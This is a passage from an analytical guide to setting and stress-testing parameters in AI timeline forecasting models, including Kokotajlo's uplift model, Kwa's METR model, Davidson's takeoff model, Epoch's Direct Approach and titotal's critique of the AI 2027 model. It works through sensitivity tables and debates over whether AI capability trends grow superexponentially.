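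Kokotajlo assumes that Anthropic's employees exaggerate but that the exaggeration has not grown much, and his own figures are consistent with this. If today's gain is really 1, the staff's figure of 3 was at least three times too high. Dividing the earlier gain of 0.25 by three gives an uplift of about 1.08 for September 2025, which is within the range from METR's experiment. A fixed error in percentage points would not cancel out this way. METR (2026) reports, in its account of a later survey, that developers in an early 2025 experiment overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. An error that large would exceed the 25% gain in the September survey.

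To correct for Mythos Preview being above trend, the AI Futures Project replaced the model's real date with the later date when a model on the trend would have reached the same score. At the resulting doubling time of 3.5 months, 3.6 doublings take about twelve and a half months, so the adjustment treats the model as having arrived five or six months early. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reaches a similar figure from the jump in the model's ECI score, but the two estimates are not independent because both rely on the same kind of benchmark index. Anthropic warns that its score for the model has large error bars, since few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it.

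The adjustment also assumes that progress will return to the old trend. Anthropic calculated that its capability score rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on where it split the trend. Anthropic did not know whether later models would keep up the faster pace. If they do, the adjustment removes an acceleration that a forecast should include.

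Kokotajlo then lengthened the doubling time from 3.5 months to 5, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose opinions he respects, sense that it is longer. Some published estimates support them. Briefly's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's estimates that AI sped up research engineering at the leading companies by a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 by April. The gain above 1 therefore grew from 0.4 to 0.6, which implies a doubling time of five or six months.

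METR's survey of 349 technical workers points to an even longer doubling time. METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, using the same wording for three dates. The median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. The first two imply a doubling time of about seven months, which with Kokotajlo's other values puts the Automated Coder 29 months away. The forecast implies a doubling time of 20 months. But most respondents don't work at leading AI companies, and their figure for 2025 relies on memory.

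The surveys alone account for eight of Kokotajlo's 21 months. The trend adjustment, which combines data with a judgment about what happens next, adds more than six months, and deferring to colleagues adds another six.

### Evidence for the threshold

Nobody has observed the uplift at which a company would rather give up its programmers than its AI. The full AI Futures Model calculates it from how coding tasks are automated, with a median of 32. Kokotajlo lowers it to 20 because the model leaves out that companies can also use AI for coding tasks that people do more efficiently. This shortens the wait by three and a half months.

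A reader of the AI Futures Project's update objected that speeding up programmers, by whatever factor, does not show that AI can work without them. The objection has some force against the three-parameter model. Suppose people still have to do 5% of the original work, and AI does the rest instantly. The programmers are 20 times as fast, but if the company fires them, the remaining 5% never gets done. So an uplift of 20 is compatible with AI that falls short of the Automated Coder. Because of the logarithm, setting the threshold somewhat too low causes only a limited error in the forecast. But if the last few tasks take years to automate, uplift could stop growing exponentially, and a higher threshold would not solve that problem.

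### A procedure for choosing a value

The same steps work for any parameter in any of the models. The example replaces Kokotajlo's figure for today's uplift with Greenblatt's.

1. **Read the definition and the unit.** The parameter is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies, and the formula counts months from the date to which that factor applies. "18% less time" and "25% more productive" have to become 1.22 and 1.25 first.
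2. **Find evidence for that quantity.** Greenblatt's 1.6 is for the right companies, but it covers research engineering as a whole, which is broader than coding.
3. **Record the source, its date and the reason for each adjustment.** An uplift of 1.6 in April is a gain of 0.6. If the gain doubles every five months, it reaches about 1.04 by August, so the value to enter is 2.04. A note of the lowest and highest plausible values will be useful for later simulations.
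4. **Change only this value and run the model.** The result is 21 months, almost exactly the same as Kokotajlo's. Entering 1.6 without bringing it up to date would give 25 months, four months too many.
5. **Save the result.** The record needs the other two values, the version of the model and the date of the run, so that someone else can repeat the calculation.

In this example, 1.6 and 2 are consistent once both figures refer to the same month. The figure of 4 from Anthropic's staff also dates from April, and at the same doubling time it would have grown to 6.2 by August.

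### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to mix definitions, because people use "uplift" for several different quantities. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for tasks that would not have been worth doing without it, such as an elaborate dashboard for a small project. Entering 3 as today's uplift gives 16 months, while entering 1.4 gives 28. Greenblatt adds that a company whose employees all work four times as fast gains much more than one that hires four times as many, yet either might appear in a survey as a fourfold increase in productivity.

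Kwa (2026) derives several kinds of uplift from one statistic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic formula multiplies a researcher's total output by the square root of 8, or 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5, partly because AI probably helps less with the most important code. Research also requires compute, so an uplift of 2.8 for researchers makes research and development as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast. A user who enters 8 as today's uplift gets 7 months, while entering 2.5 gives 18 months and entering 1.8 gives 23 months.

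None of these three numbers is necessarily right for the field. The speedup per hour of coding depends on how people have rearranged their time. Kwa calculates a speedup of 4.8 if they now spend 83% of their time coding, and 23 if they spend 17%. All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, but AI may well write longer code for the same function. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

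Another error is to count the same evidence in two parameters. A user who accepts Anthropic's April survey might enter 4 for today's uplift and also use it to calculate a doubling time of two months. The result is 5 months. If the true figure in April was 2 and the September figure was correct, the doubling time is 3.5 months and the result is 15. The exaggerated April figure would then shorten the forecast by ten months, because it raises both the starting point and the growth rate. A user who distrusts surveys can also double-count that doubt by lowering today's uplift, lengthening the doubling time and then adding a year to the final date. It helps to correct the survey figure once and calculate both parameters from the corrected figure.

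A user can also change a value without noticing that another was calibrated to it. If the frontier's ECI score rises 15 points a year, a five-month doubling time means the gain doubles every 6.25 points, and the Automated Coder is about 27 points away. If the user then raises the rate to 20 points a year but leaves the doubling time at five months, the date stays the same, because the distance to the Automated Coder also grows, to 35 points. To see the effect of faster progress, the user has to keep the 6.25 points per doubling and shorten the doubling time to 3.75 months.

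The hardest error to detect is adjusting the values until a preferred date appears. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, an uplift of 4 today and a threshold of 20, the Automated Coder is 9 months away. With a doubling time of 7 months, an uplift of 1.2 and a threshold of 32, it is 51 months away. A user could cite a source for each of these six values, so citing sources does not prevent a biased selection.

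The AI Futures Project's forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing values, except that Lifland saw the results of the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo says he guessed the values without working out the resulting date in his head. Avoiding the results is a useful precaution, but forecasters who have published dates for years know whether each value makes the forecast earlier or later, and readers cannot check what influenced them.

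A user can take the same precaution by writing down all three values and the reasons for them before calculating anything. If the date is surprising, the user can reasonably look at the evidence again, but the record should include both the first and revised results, and a note on whether a less surprising date would have prompted the same second look.

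## Changing one parameter at a time

A one-at-a-time test shows which assumption moves a forecast most. The user chooses a low and a high value for each parameter, runs the model with each value, and ranks the parameters by the gap between the two resulting dates. In the simplest version, the other parameters stay at their central values.

The three-parameter uplift model is small enough to test by hand. Changing the doubling time from 3.5 to 7 months moves the date by 15 months, and changing today's uplift from 4 to 1.2 moves it by 20 months. Changing the threshold from 20 to 32 moves the date by only four months, so the threshold ranks last. But if a user thinks the threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 100, the gap is 17 months and the threshold ranks second. A parameter's rank therefore depends on both how strongly it affects the date and how unsure the user is about its value.

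A ranking of parameters is fair only if their ranges are all set the same way, for instance from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the user's beliefs about each one. If one range covers every conceivable value and another covers only the likely ones, the first parameter will look more important than it is.

Holding the other parameters at their medians takes only two runs per tested parameter, and anyone can repeat it. Alternatively, the user can fix the tested parameter, draw the others at random many times, and record the median date. This takes longer, but it averages over the combinations the user considers possible instead of relying on one that may not be typical.

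### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa's model for METR is a good subject for the test because it has so few parameters. Its two equations are easier to use if we divide the first by $S$, to get a growth rate, and write the second in terms of odds:

$$\frac{S'}{S} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{-\beta} \qquad\qquad \frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{CS}{E}\right)^{v}$$

As before, $S$ is software efficiency, $S'$ is how fast it rises, $L$ is human labour, $C$ is compute, $f$ is the automated fraction of research tasks and $E$ is the effective compute at which $f$ is one half. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labour and compute, and $\beta$ sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

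The remaining symbol, $v$, is the speed at which capability becomes automation. Kwa gives a range for its reciprocal, $1/v$. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of $e^{1/v}$ to raise automation from 50% to 73%, which is 4.5-fold at the bottom of Kwa's range and 67-fold at the top.

Five of the eight assumptions have ranges. Kwa draws a value for each independently from a triangular distribution, in which probability peaks at one value and falls to zero at both ends of the range. The other three have a single value or path. Software efficiency starts out growing 5-fold a year, and staff growth falls to 10% a year after 2029. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold in 2030, slowing to 1.25-fold in 2058.

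The median date for more than 99% automation of AI research is late 2032, although the note's closing observations give mid-2032. In most runs, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

METR describes three of the model's assumptions as deliberately conservative: time horizon does not grow superexponentially, automation never reaches 100%, and extra labour on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another.

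Kwa also drops time horizon and the separate treatment of research taste. Time horizon is left out partly because changing its growth parameter shifts the AI Futures Model's date so much. The separate treatment of research taste takes about six parameters in that model.

Some simplifications make the date earlier instead. Kwa acknowledges that letting compute substitute more freely for labour does this. He also assumes that AI is never the bottleneck on a task it can do, which probably makes the date earlier too. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, AI coders are at first only somewhat faster than people. None of these simplifications is a parameter, so varying the parameters leaves them all unchanged.

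### Which parameters move Kwa's date

Kwa fixed one parameter at a time, sampled the others, and plotted the median year of 99% automation. High $\beta$ and high $1/v$ delayed it most, and the other parameters had modest effects.

The table approximates this test with single runs. Each run solves the two equations in yearly steps with the other parameters at the middle of their ranges, so the dates are not Kwa's own. The central run reaches 99% in early 2033, a few months after Kwa's median.

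| Parameter | Range | Date at the favourable end | Date at the unfavourable end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowness of automation, $1/v$ | 1.5 to 4.2 | Late 2028 | Early 2038 | 9 years |
| Diminishing returns, $\beta$ | 0.3 to 1 | Early 2030 | Mid-2035 | 5½ years |
| Automation in January 2026, $f$ | 25% to 50% | Early 2032 | Early 2034 | 2 years |
| Combined returns, $\alpha+\zeta$ | 0.8 to 1 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2033 | 1 year |
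| Labour's share, $\alpha/(\alpha+\zeta)$ | 0.12 to 0.35 | Early 2033 | Early 2033 | 2 months |

Slowness ($1/v$) comes first because it scales the whole distance to the milestone. Going from 37.5% automation, the middle of Kwa's range, to 99% raises the odds 165-fold. Effective compute then has to grow by a factor of $165^{1/v}$, which is about 2,000 if $1/v$ is 1.5 and 2 billion if it is 4.2. The present level of automation matters much less because it changes only the starting point. Starting at 50% instead of 25% reduces the required rise in the odds from 297-fold to 99-fold.

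The effect of $\beta$ compounds each year. While software efficiency $S$ grows 5-fold a year, the term $S^{-\beta}$ divides its growth rate by 1.6 each year if $\beta$ is 0.3, or by 5 if $\beta$ is 1. Growth in staff and compute, at the middle values, initially multiplies the rate by about 2.2 a year. So even before automation helps, software progress speeds up if $\beta$ is 0.3 and slows sharply if it is 1.

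Labour's share matters little, although economists might expect it to matter a great deal because it determines how much automation speeds up research. Kwa explains that labour and compute are both growing fast, so shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the total. In the central run, by the start of 2033, the staff has grown 12-fold and works on about a sixtieth of its original share of tasks. Each remaining task therefore gets about 700 times as much labour, while compute has grown about 260-fold.

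### Can one unfavourable value push the date past 2036?

Kwa concludes that any reasonable timeline model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In support, he reports that slowness ($1/v$) must exceed 3.6 to push the date into 2036, and that a $\beta$ of 0.9 still gives 2034. He infers that both would have to be high to get a date after 2036.

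The single runs agree closely with Kwa's two figures, giving the end of 2035 with $1/v$ at 3.6 and late 2034 with $\beta$ at 0.9. But his range for $1/v$ extends to 4.2, so by his own figures slow automation is enough without a high $\beta$. If the distribution peaks in the middle of the range, $1/v$ exceeds 3.6 in about 10% of draws. Kwa notes that the AI researcher David Rein would use a range of 2.1 to 4.2, which raises the share to about 16%.

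The reverse does hold, since no value of $\beta$ in Kwa's range gives 2036 while the other parameters stay in the middle of their ranges. With $\beta$ at 1, however, $1/v$ needs to be only about 3 to give 2036, which is slightly above the middle of its range. With $\beta$ at 0.3, even the slowest automation in the range gives late 2032.

These thresholds also refer to median dates. When Kwa's median for a given $1/v$ is 2036, half the runs with that value finish later. To find the probability of a date after 2036, a reader needs the full distribution.

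The claim depends more on the compute path, which has no range. If compute takes twice as long to double from 2029 onwards, the central date moves back almost three years, to late 2035, which is a longer delay than raising $\beta$ to 1 causes. This does not contradict Kwa, who counts slower growth in compute and staff around 2030 as part of hitting a wall. But readers who doubt that AI companies will keep buying chips at the assumed pace should test the compute path first, even though it does not appear in the ranking.

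The milestone also has no range. In the central run, automation passes 95% in 2030 and 99.9% in 2037. Someone who thinks the last 1% of research tasks includes the ones that matter could keep all of Kwa's parameters and still have reason to expect a date after 2036.

### The Full Takeoff Model: length and date

The Full Takeoff Model's parameters are ranked by their effect on the length of the takeoff rather than the date. The takeoff runs from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks. The test compares each parameter's conservative and aggressive values while keeping the other parameters at their best guesses. Epoch AI calls the analysis "superficial".

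Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy, the funder where he worked, lists the seven most important parameters in order:

1. The effective compute needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks as well as a professional.
2. The FLOP gap, or how many times more effective compute AGI needs than AI that can do 20% of those tasks.
3. The penalty for adding researchers in parallel, since doubling the staff less than doubles progress.
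4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy.
6. How much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How far longer thinking by a finished AI can replace some of the training.

The summary does not give the change in takeoff length for each parameter. It does report what happens when the first one changes and the others vary at random. Lowering the median requirement from $10^{36}$ to $10^{31}$ operations shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years. It also moves the median date for full automation from 2043 to 2034. (Another published median for the model is 2045.)

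This ranking is a poor guide for a user who cares about the date. Davidson's best guess for the FLOP gap is 10,000-fold, but he considers anything from 10-fold to 100 million-fold plausible. If the requirement for AGI stays the same, a narrow gap (the "aggressive" value) shortens the takeoff but makes AGI arrive later, because AI that could help with research also arrives later. Including the effect controlled by the seventh parameter brings Davidson's best-guess date forward by about five years, even though that parameter might look unimportant.

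Changing one parameter at a time can also produce combinations of values that could not be true. Suppose a user lowers the requirement for AGI to $10^{28}$ operations but leaves the gap at 10,000-fold. AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks would then need only $10^{24}$ operations. Developers had already passed that level when Davidson wrote, without producing such an AI.

In the random simulations, Davidson redrew the parameters whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. Partly for this reason, the median takeoff in the simulations is about three years, compared with five in the best-guess run. The one-at-a-time test varies each parameter from the five-year case, so its starting point is a slower takeoff than in most of Davidson's simulations.

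### A reader's test of the Direct Approach

Readers can run these tests without the modelers' help. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes how one research group changed the settings of Epoch AI's Direct Approach when the model still had a web interface. The group tried different ranges for the slowdown factor, which accounts for human judges being slower than an ideal judge, and changed the length of text over which the AI must pass as a human expert.

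| Change | Median date for transformative AI |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's settings (slowdown factor of 6.6 to 433) | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 2039 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 |
| Required length ten times greater | 2057 |

The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. A lower slowdown factor means sharper judges, so the AI needs more training to fool them. The first change lowers the middle of the range from about 53 to 22 and also narrows the range, so some of the six-year delay could come from the smaller uncertainty rather than the lower value.

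Changes in the opposite direction had much less effect, and the earliest median the group could produce was 2025. The default settings assume that transformative AI needs more than the roughly $10^{25}$ operations that developers had already used in a training run. This limits how early the date can be, however favourable the other values are. The small effect comes from this assumption, so it is not evidence that the two parameters matter little in that direction.

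The test also varies the slowdown factor and the required length separately, although only their ratio matters. The model multiplies the length an ideal judge would need by the slowdown factor and compares the result with the required length, so dividing the slowdown factor by ten has the same effect as multiplying the required length by ten. A ranking that includes both parameters could therefore list the same uncertainty in first and second place. Testing the ratio would be clearer.

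The web page had no control for the scaling law, so Convergence Analysis changed it in Epoch AI's code, replacing the original coefficients with ones that Epoch AI had re-estimated from the same data. The median moved ten years earlier, from 2054 to 2044, a shift that a user who tested only the web page's controls would have missed. The size of the shift is more informative than either date because the code's defaults differ from the web page's.

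### When parameters interact

A one-at-a-time test measures each parameter's effect at a single setting of the others. In Kwa's model, those effects depend heavily on that setting. The next table varies $\beta$ and $1/v$ together, using the same single-run approximation.

| | $1/v$ = 1.5 | $1/v$ = 2.85 | $1/v$ = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ = 0.3 | Early 2028 | Early 2030 | Late 2032 |
| $\beta$ = 0.65 | Late 2028 | Early 2033 | Early 2038 |
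| $\beta$ = 1 | Late 2029 | Mid-2035 | Early 2042 |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 1 delays the milestone by less than two years if automation is fast, which a user might reasonably ignore, but by almost ten years if automation is slow. Slow automation requires far more growth in software efficiency, so diminishing returns have longer to build up. More of that growth also has to come after 2029, when staff and compute are growing more slowly.

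The combined effect therefore differs from the sum of the separate effects. Starting from early 2033, the low value of $\beta$ brings the date forward by three years and the low value of $1/v$ by about four. Adding these shifts gives the end of 2025, before the simulation starts, but the equations give early 2028 when both values are low. In the other direction, adding the two delays gives a date in the second half of 2040, more than a year earlier than the equations give.

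Labour's share is an even more extreme case. With Kwa's input series, changing it moves the date by only two months. But if compute stops growing at the start of 2029 while staff numbers keep rising by 10% a year, the central run reaches 99% automation around 2100 with a share of 0.12 and in the early 2060s with a share of 0.35. Labour is then the only input still growing, so the forecast depends heavily on how much labour can achieve alone. A user who had removed the parameter after the first test could not see this effect.

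The simplest precaution is to repeat the test from a second starting point, such as a slow-automation case or one where compute growth stalls. If a parameter has little effect from both starting points, the user can more safely leave it alone. A grid like the one above takes nine runs for each pair of the two or three highest-ranked parameters. Checking all ten pairs of Kwa's five ranged parameters would take at most 90 runs. The AI Futures Model's 33 parameters form 528 pairs, so a user has to choose which ones to check. A ranking from a single starting point may leave out the pair that matters.

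## Testing the assumed shape of the capability trend

Models that extrapolate time horizon, unlike Kwa's model, require an assumption about whether each doubling takes as long as the one before. Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same time and superexponential if each is shorter than the last. This choice can change the forecast date more than most others.

### Why shrinking doublings reach infinity

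Suppose the first doubling takes $T$ months and each later one is shorter than the last by a fraction $d$. The first $n$ doublings then take

$$t_n = T + T(1-d) + \dots + T(1-d)^{n-1} = T \times \frac{1-(1-d)^n}{d}$$

The right-hand side comes from multiplying the sum by $1-d$ and subtracting the result from the original sum. Everything cancels except $T$ and $T(1-d)^n$, which leaves $d \times t_n = T - T(1-d)^n$. As $n$ grows, $(1-d)^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds $T/d$. If $T$ is four months and $d$ is 0.1, the horizon passes every finite length within 40 months.

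The AI Futures Model has a slider for this called the doubling difficulty growth factor. It equals $1-d$, so a setting of 0.9 makes each doubling 10% easier than the last.

The table starts from an invented horizon of 16 hours and a first doubling that takes four months. It gives the months needed to reach horizons of 2,000 hours (one year of full-time work) and 200,000 hours (100 years).

| Each doubling, against the one before | 2,000 hours | 200,000 hours | Infinite horizon |
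|---|---|---|---|
| 15% shorter | 18 | 24 | 27 |
| 10% shorter | 21 | 30 | 40 |
| The same up to 160 hours, then 10% shorter | 26 | 40 | 53 |
| The same | 28 | 54 | Never |
| 10% longer | 38 | 106 | Never |

Raising the requirement from a year of work to a century adds 27 months to the forecast if every doubling takes the same time, but fewer than ten months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The requirement therefore matters much less when doublings speed up, as in the toy forecast.

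Changing the doubling time can have the same effect on a forecast as changing the trend's shape. A steady three-month doubling time reaches 2,000 hours in 21 months, and so does an initial four-month doubling time if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The forecasts differ only at longer horizons, with the steady trend reaching 200,000 hours in 41 months instead of 30. A user could account for fast recent progress by entering a shorter doubling time or a growth factor below 1, but entering both because of the same data would count it twice.

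New data take a long time to show which trend is right. After a year, the steady four-month trend in the table gives a horizon of 128 hours, and the trend with 10% shrinkage gives 167. METR's confidence intervals are often wider than this difference. The curves differ by a factor of two only after about 17 months, when the horizons would be about 300 and 610 hours.

The AI Futures Model applies the formula to effective compute instead of calendar time, so each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller increase in effective compute than the last. At Kwa's typical growth rate of 13-fold a year, the 40 months in the table correspond to a rise in effective compute of about 5,000-fold. If the growth rate halves after two years because money or chips run short, the horizon becomes infinite after 56 months instead of 40. If AI doubles the growth rate after two years, the horizon becomes infinite after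 32 months. A trend that is exponential in effective compute can also become superexponential in calendar time once AI speeds up research.

### The curves in the *AI 2027* model

The time-horizon version of the *AI 2027* model gives considerable weight to both exponential and superexponential growth. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) start from METR's estimate of 15 minutes for the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Their median for the first doubling is 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland gives 45% probability to doublings that all take the same time, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic's probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

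Lifland and Jurkovic disagree widely about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median is ten years of work, and Jurkovic's is a month and a half. The next table shows how many months the formula gives for each requirement, using their median doubling time.

| Each doubling, against the one before | Jurkovic's requirement (250 hours) | Lifland's requirement (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
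| 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |
| The same | 45 | 73 |
| 10% longer | 71 | 168 |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's, which makes a difference of 28 months if doublings are steady. With Lifland's requirement, the choice between steady and shrinking doublings makes a difference of 36 months, so the assumed shape of the trend matters more than the 80-fold gap between the requirements.

The model then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough to count as a superhuman coder, and subtracts about one because companies have better AI internally than they release. It also shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up research. This last adjustment brings the forecasts for the two shapes closer together, because it cuts the most from the later part of a long wait. With Lifland's median values, the AI Futures Project reports that a superhuman coder arrives in January 2027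 if doubling times shrink and in September 2028 if they stay constant.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the pseudonymous forum user titotal published a long critique of this model. One finding was that changing the starting horizon while keeping $T$ and $d$ the same does not affect when the horizon becomes infinite, because the limit $T/d$ does not contain the starting horizon.

The formula can give strange results. Suppose AI in 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 60 billion times shorter. If every doubling took the same amount of time, this would delay reaching Lifland's requirement by 13 years. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the delay would be eight months.

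The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), where Lifland argues that how easy it is to double the horizon depends on the AI's capability, not on the date. On this view, anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, so that the doubling time is back to 4.5 months when the AI reaches a 15-minute horizon. This shifts the whole curve to the right.

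If a user lowers the starting horizon by $k$ doublings, the corrected first doubling takes $T/(1-d)^k$. For example, cutting the starting horizon in the first table from 16 hours to 4 makes $k$ equal to 2 and lengthens the first doubling from 4 months to 4.9. Reaching 2,000 hours then takes about nine months longer. If the user lowers the starting horizon without correcting the first doubling time, the delay is less than four months.

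The correction makes sense if the user is imagining a weaker AI, but not if they think METR overstates every horizon by a factor of four. Dividing all the horizons by four leaves the observed doubling time unchanged, so that user should keep $T$ at four months.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. They matched the past about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months for that year. A set of six curves, each with some argument for ignoring inconvenient data, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit, and considers this a good part of the critique.

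titotal found a more consequential error by running the model backwards to check whether it reproduced the past. The model assumed that AI was already making research progress 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Between those points, the gain (the speed minus 1) was supposed to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied exponential growth to the speed itself. As a result, the model put progress halfway to the superhuman coder at 3.06 times the normal speed instead of 1.87. Before 2025, it gave speeds below 1, as if AI had been slowing research down.

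Correcting this error alone moved the median date nine months later. It also changed which shape seemed to fit past data. With the error, titotal found that a constant doubling time matched METR's data reasonably well and a shrinking doubling time matched it poorly. After the correction, a shrinking doubling time fit much better, while a constant one fit the earliest three points worse. Lifland attributes the improved fit largely to luck, because the group had not compared the model with past data before publishing it.

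A good fit to past horizons is weak evidence for either shape, because the comparison tests the whole model at once. Here, an error in the code for research speed made one shape look good and the other bad. The AI Futures Project also gives less weight to the oldest data points, because METR measured the horizons of early AI models with a different set of very short tasks.

Another objection was that the model included no uncertainty for some influential numbers. Every simulation started at a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, and every superexponential run made each doubling exactly 10% shorter than the last. The AI Futures Project replied that uncertainty about the starting horizon would not affect the results much. Lifland had already added uncertainty about the 10% figure in a May 2025 update, and this moved the median by only one month.

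The rate matters despite that small shift. With Lifland's requirement and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the formula gives 51 months if doublings shrink by 5% and 22 months if they shrink by 20%. Runs with earlier and later arrival dates can largely cancel out in the median, so a user who wants to know how much a parameter matters should also look at individual runs.

titotal also discovered that a graph published with *AI 2027* did not come from the model. The AI Futures Project had drawn a simplified curve, intending each doubling to be 15% easier than the last. It later found that the code had instead made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier. The resulting curve rose faster in 2025 than nearly all of the model's own simulations. A reader who compares new results with a published curve should first check that the model can produce that curve with its stated settings.

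### What the authors changed

The May 2025 update replaced the fixed probability of superexponential growth with one that rises as horizons get longer. A simulation can now start with a constant doubling time and switch to a shrinking one later, as in the third row of the first table. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, this made the median of the time-horizon version five months later. Lifland also advises anyone who lowers the starting horizon a lot to lower the initial probability of superexponential growth.

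The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting all the problems they had pointed out, and a few smaller ones the group found itself, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

Lifland kept superexponential growth. The *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes that the original justification for it was underdeveloped but says its 45% weight should have been higher. For the AI Futures Model, Lifland chose a median growth factor of 0.92, which makes each doubling 8% easier than the last. A factor of 0.7 would fit past horizons poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends.

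Lifland also estimated how hard successive doublings should be, without knowing what the estimates would imply for the model. The estimates suggested that the formula makes doublings get easier too early. Lifland expects substantial acceleration to begin at horizons of weeks to months, because a four-month project involves much more planning and error correction than a one-month project, while a four-hour and a one-hour project differ less in this respect. But Lifland found no equally simple formula that fit these intuitions better, so the old one stayed in the model.

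### The effect in the AI Futures Model

In his note for METR, Kwa argues that time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the growth factor precisely. A reader with no firm view on that factor would have to accept the whole range from 2028 to 2049 before considering any other uncertainty.

Kokotajlo's December 2025 tests used less extreme settings. A steady trend put the Automated Coder in 2034, five years later than his superexponential trend did. A four-month doubling time gave 2030, which cancels most of that delay, just as a three-month doubling time made up for the change in shape in the first table.

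The steady trend gives 2034 with Kokotajlo's values, so dates near 2049 probably require each doubling to take longer than the last, or a much longer doubling time from the start. Kwa's range and Kokotajlo's five-year shift are therefore answers to different questions. Someone sure that doublings will not lengthen can ignore much of Kwa's range.

The shape matters more here than in the *AI 2027* model, where the same change moved the date by 20 months. One likely reason is that, in the newer model, AI helps less before it can automate all coding, and compute and staff grow more slowly. Because of both differences, any extra effective compute that the steady trend requires takes longer to accumulate.

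### Arguments over superexponential growth

Lifland's main argument is that time horizons must at some point start growing faster than exponentially if developers can use a finite amount of effective compute to build an AI that is better than human programmers at tasks of every length. METR defines the length of a task by how long people take to do it, so such an AI would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

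METR's measure, however, requires the AI to succeed at a fixed rate, such as 80%, not simply to do better than people. An AI could beat people at every task length and still fall below 80% on very long tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic made this point themselves in April 2025 and noted that people's success rates also fall as tasks get longer. Lifland now thinks a superintelligent AI's success rate would probably either rise with task length or level off above 80%.

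To support this, Lifland imagines human programmers working 100 times as fast, who could make 100 attempts at a task in the time an ordinary programmer makes one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%. At a million times the speed, a chance of less than two in a million per attempt would be enough. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmers can tell when one has worked. Both assumptions are doubtful for a project that takes decades, where the same missing idea could ruin every attempt.

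Even if the horizon must become infinite, the argument does not establish when growth starts to accelerate. Lifland finds it conceivable that the trend stays close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, but thinks such an abrupt change is less likely than a gradual one. The uncertain timing is the argument's weakest point for forecasting the Automated Coder. In the first table, delaying the acceleration until horizons reach 160 hours removes most of its effect on the date when they reach 2,000 hours, even though the horizon still becomes infinite in under five years.

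Lifland also replies to people who think the final horizon will be finite but enormous, perhaps a million years. If other methods predict superintelligence fairly soon, he argues, an exponential trend might be too slow to reach that horizon in time. But going from 16 hours to a million years of work takes only nine years at a four-month doubling time, and almost 16 at a seven-month doubling time. His argument is therefore much weaker if the recent pace continues.

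A second argument is based on the skills that long tasks require. Someone working on a project for months has to repeatedly divide it into parts, try them, notice mistakes and revise the plan. Lifland expects these skills to transfer between long tasks better than the specialized knowledge that short tasks need. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should then take less additional effective compute than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

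Lifland and Jurkovic say this might fail because AI developers may have to train extensively on tasks of each new length, in which case longer horizons could take increasingly more resources to reach. AI has also relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do, so what makes long projects easier for an experienced programmer may not help an AI as much.

People who reject an infinite horizon often have another definition in mind. If the horizon measures the number of steps in a task, or some other inherent difficulty, some tasks will always be too hard for an AI. Lifland accepts that superexponential growth is less convincing on that definition, but says nobody has made the definition precise enough to extrapolate. A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog called superexponential trends "unphysical" and argued that an exponential is usually the right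 choice. That is a reasonable objection to taking the curve literally near infinity, but a weaker one to using it for a few doublings.

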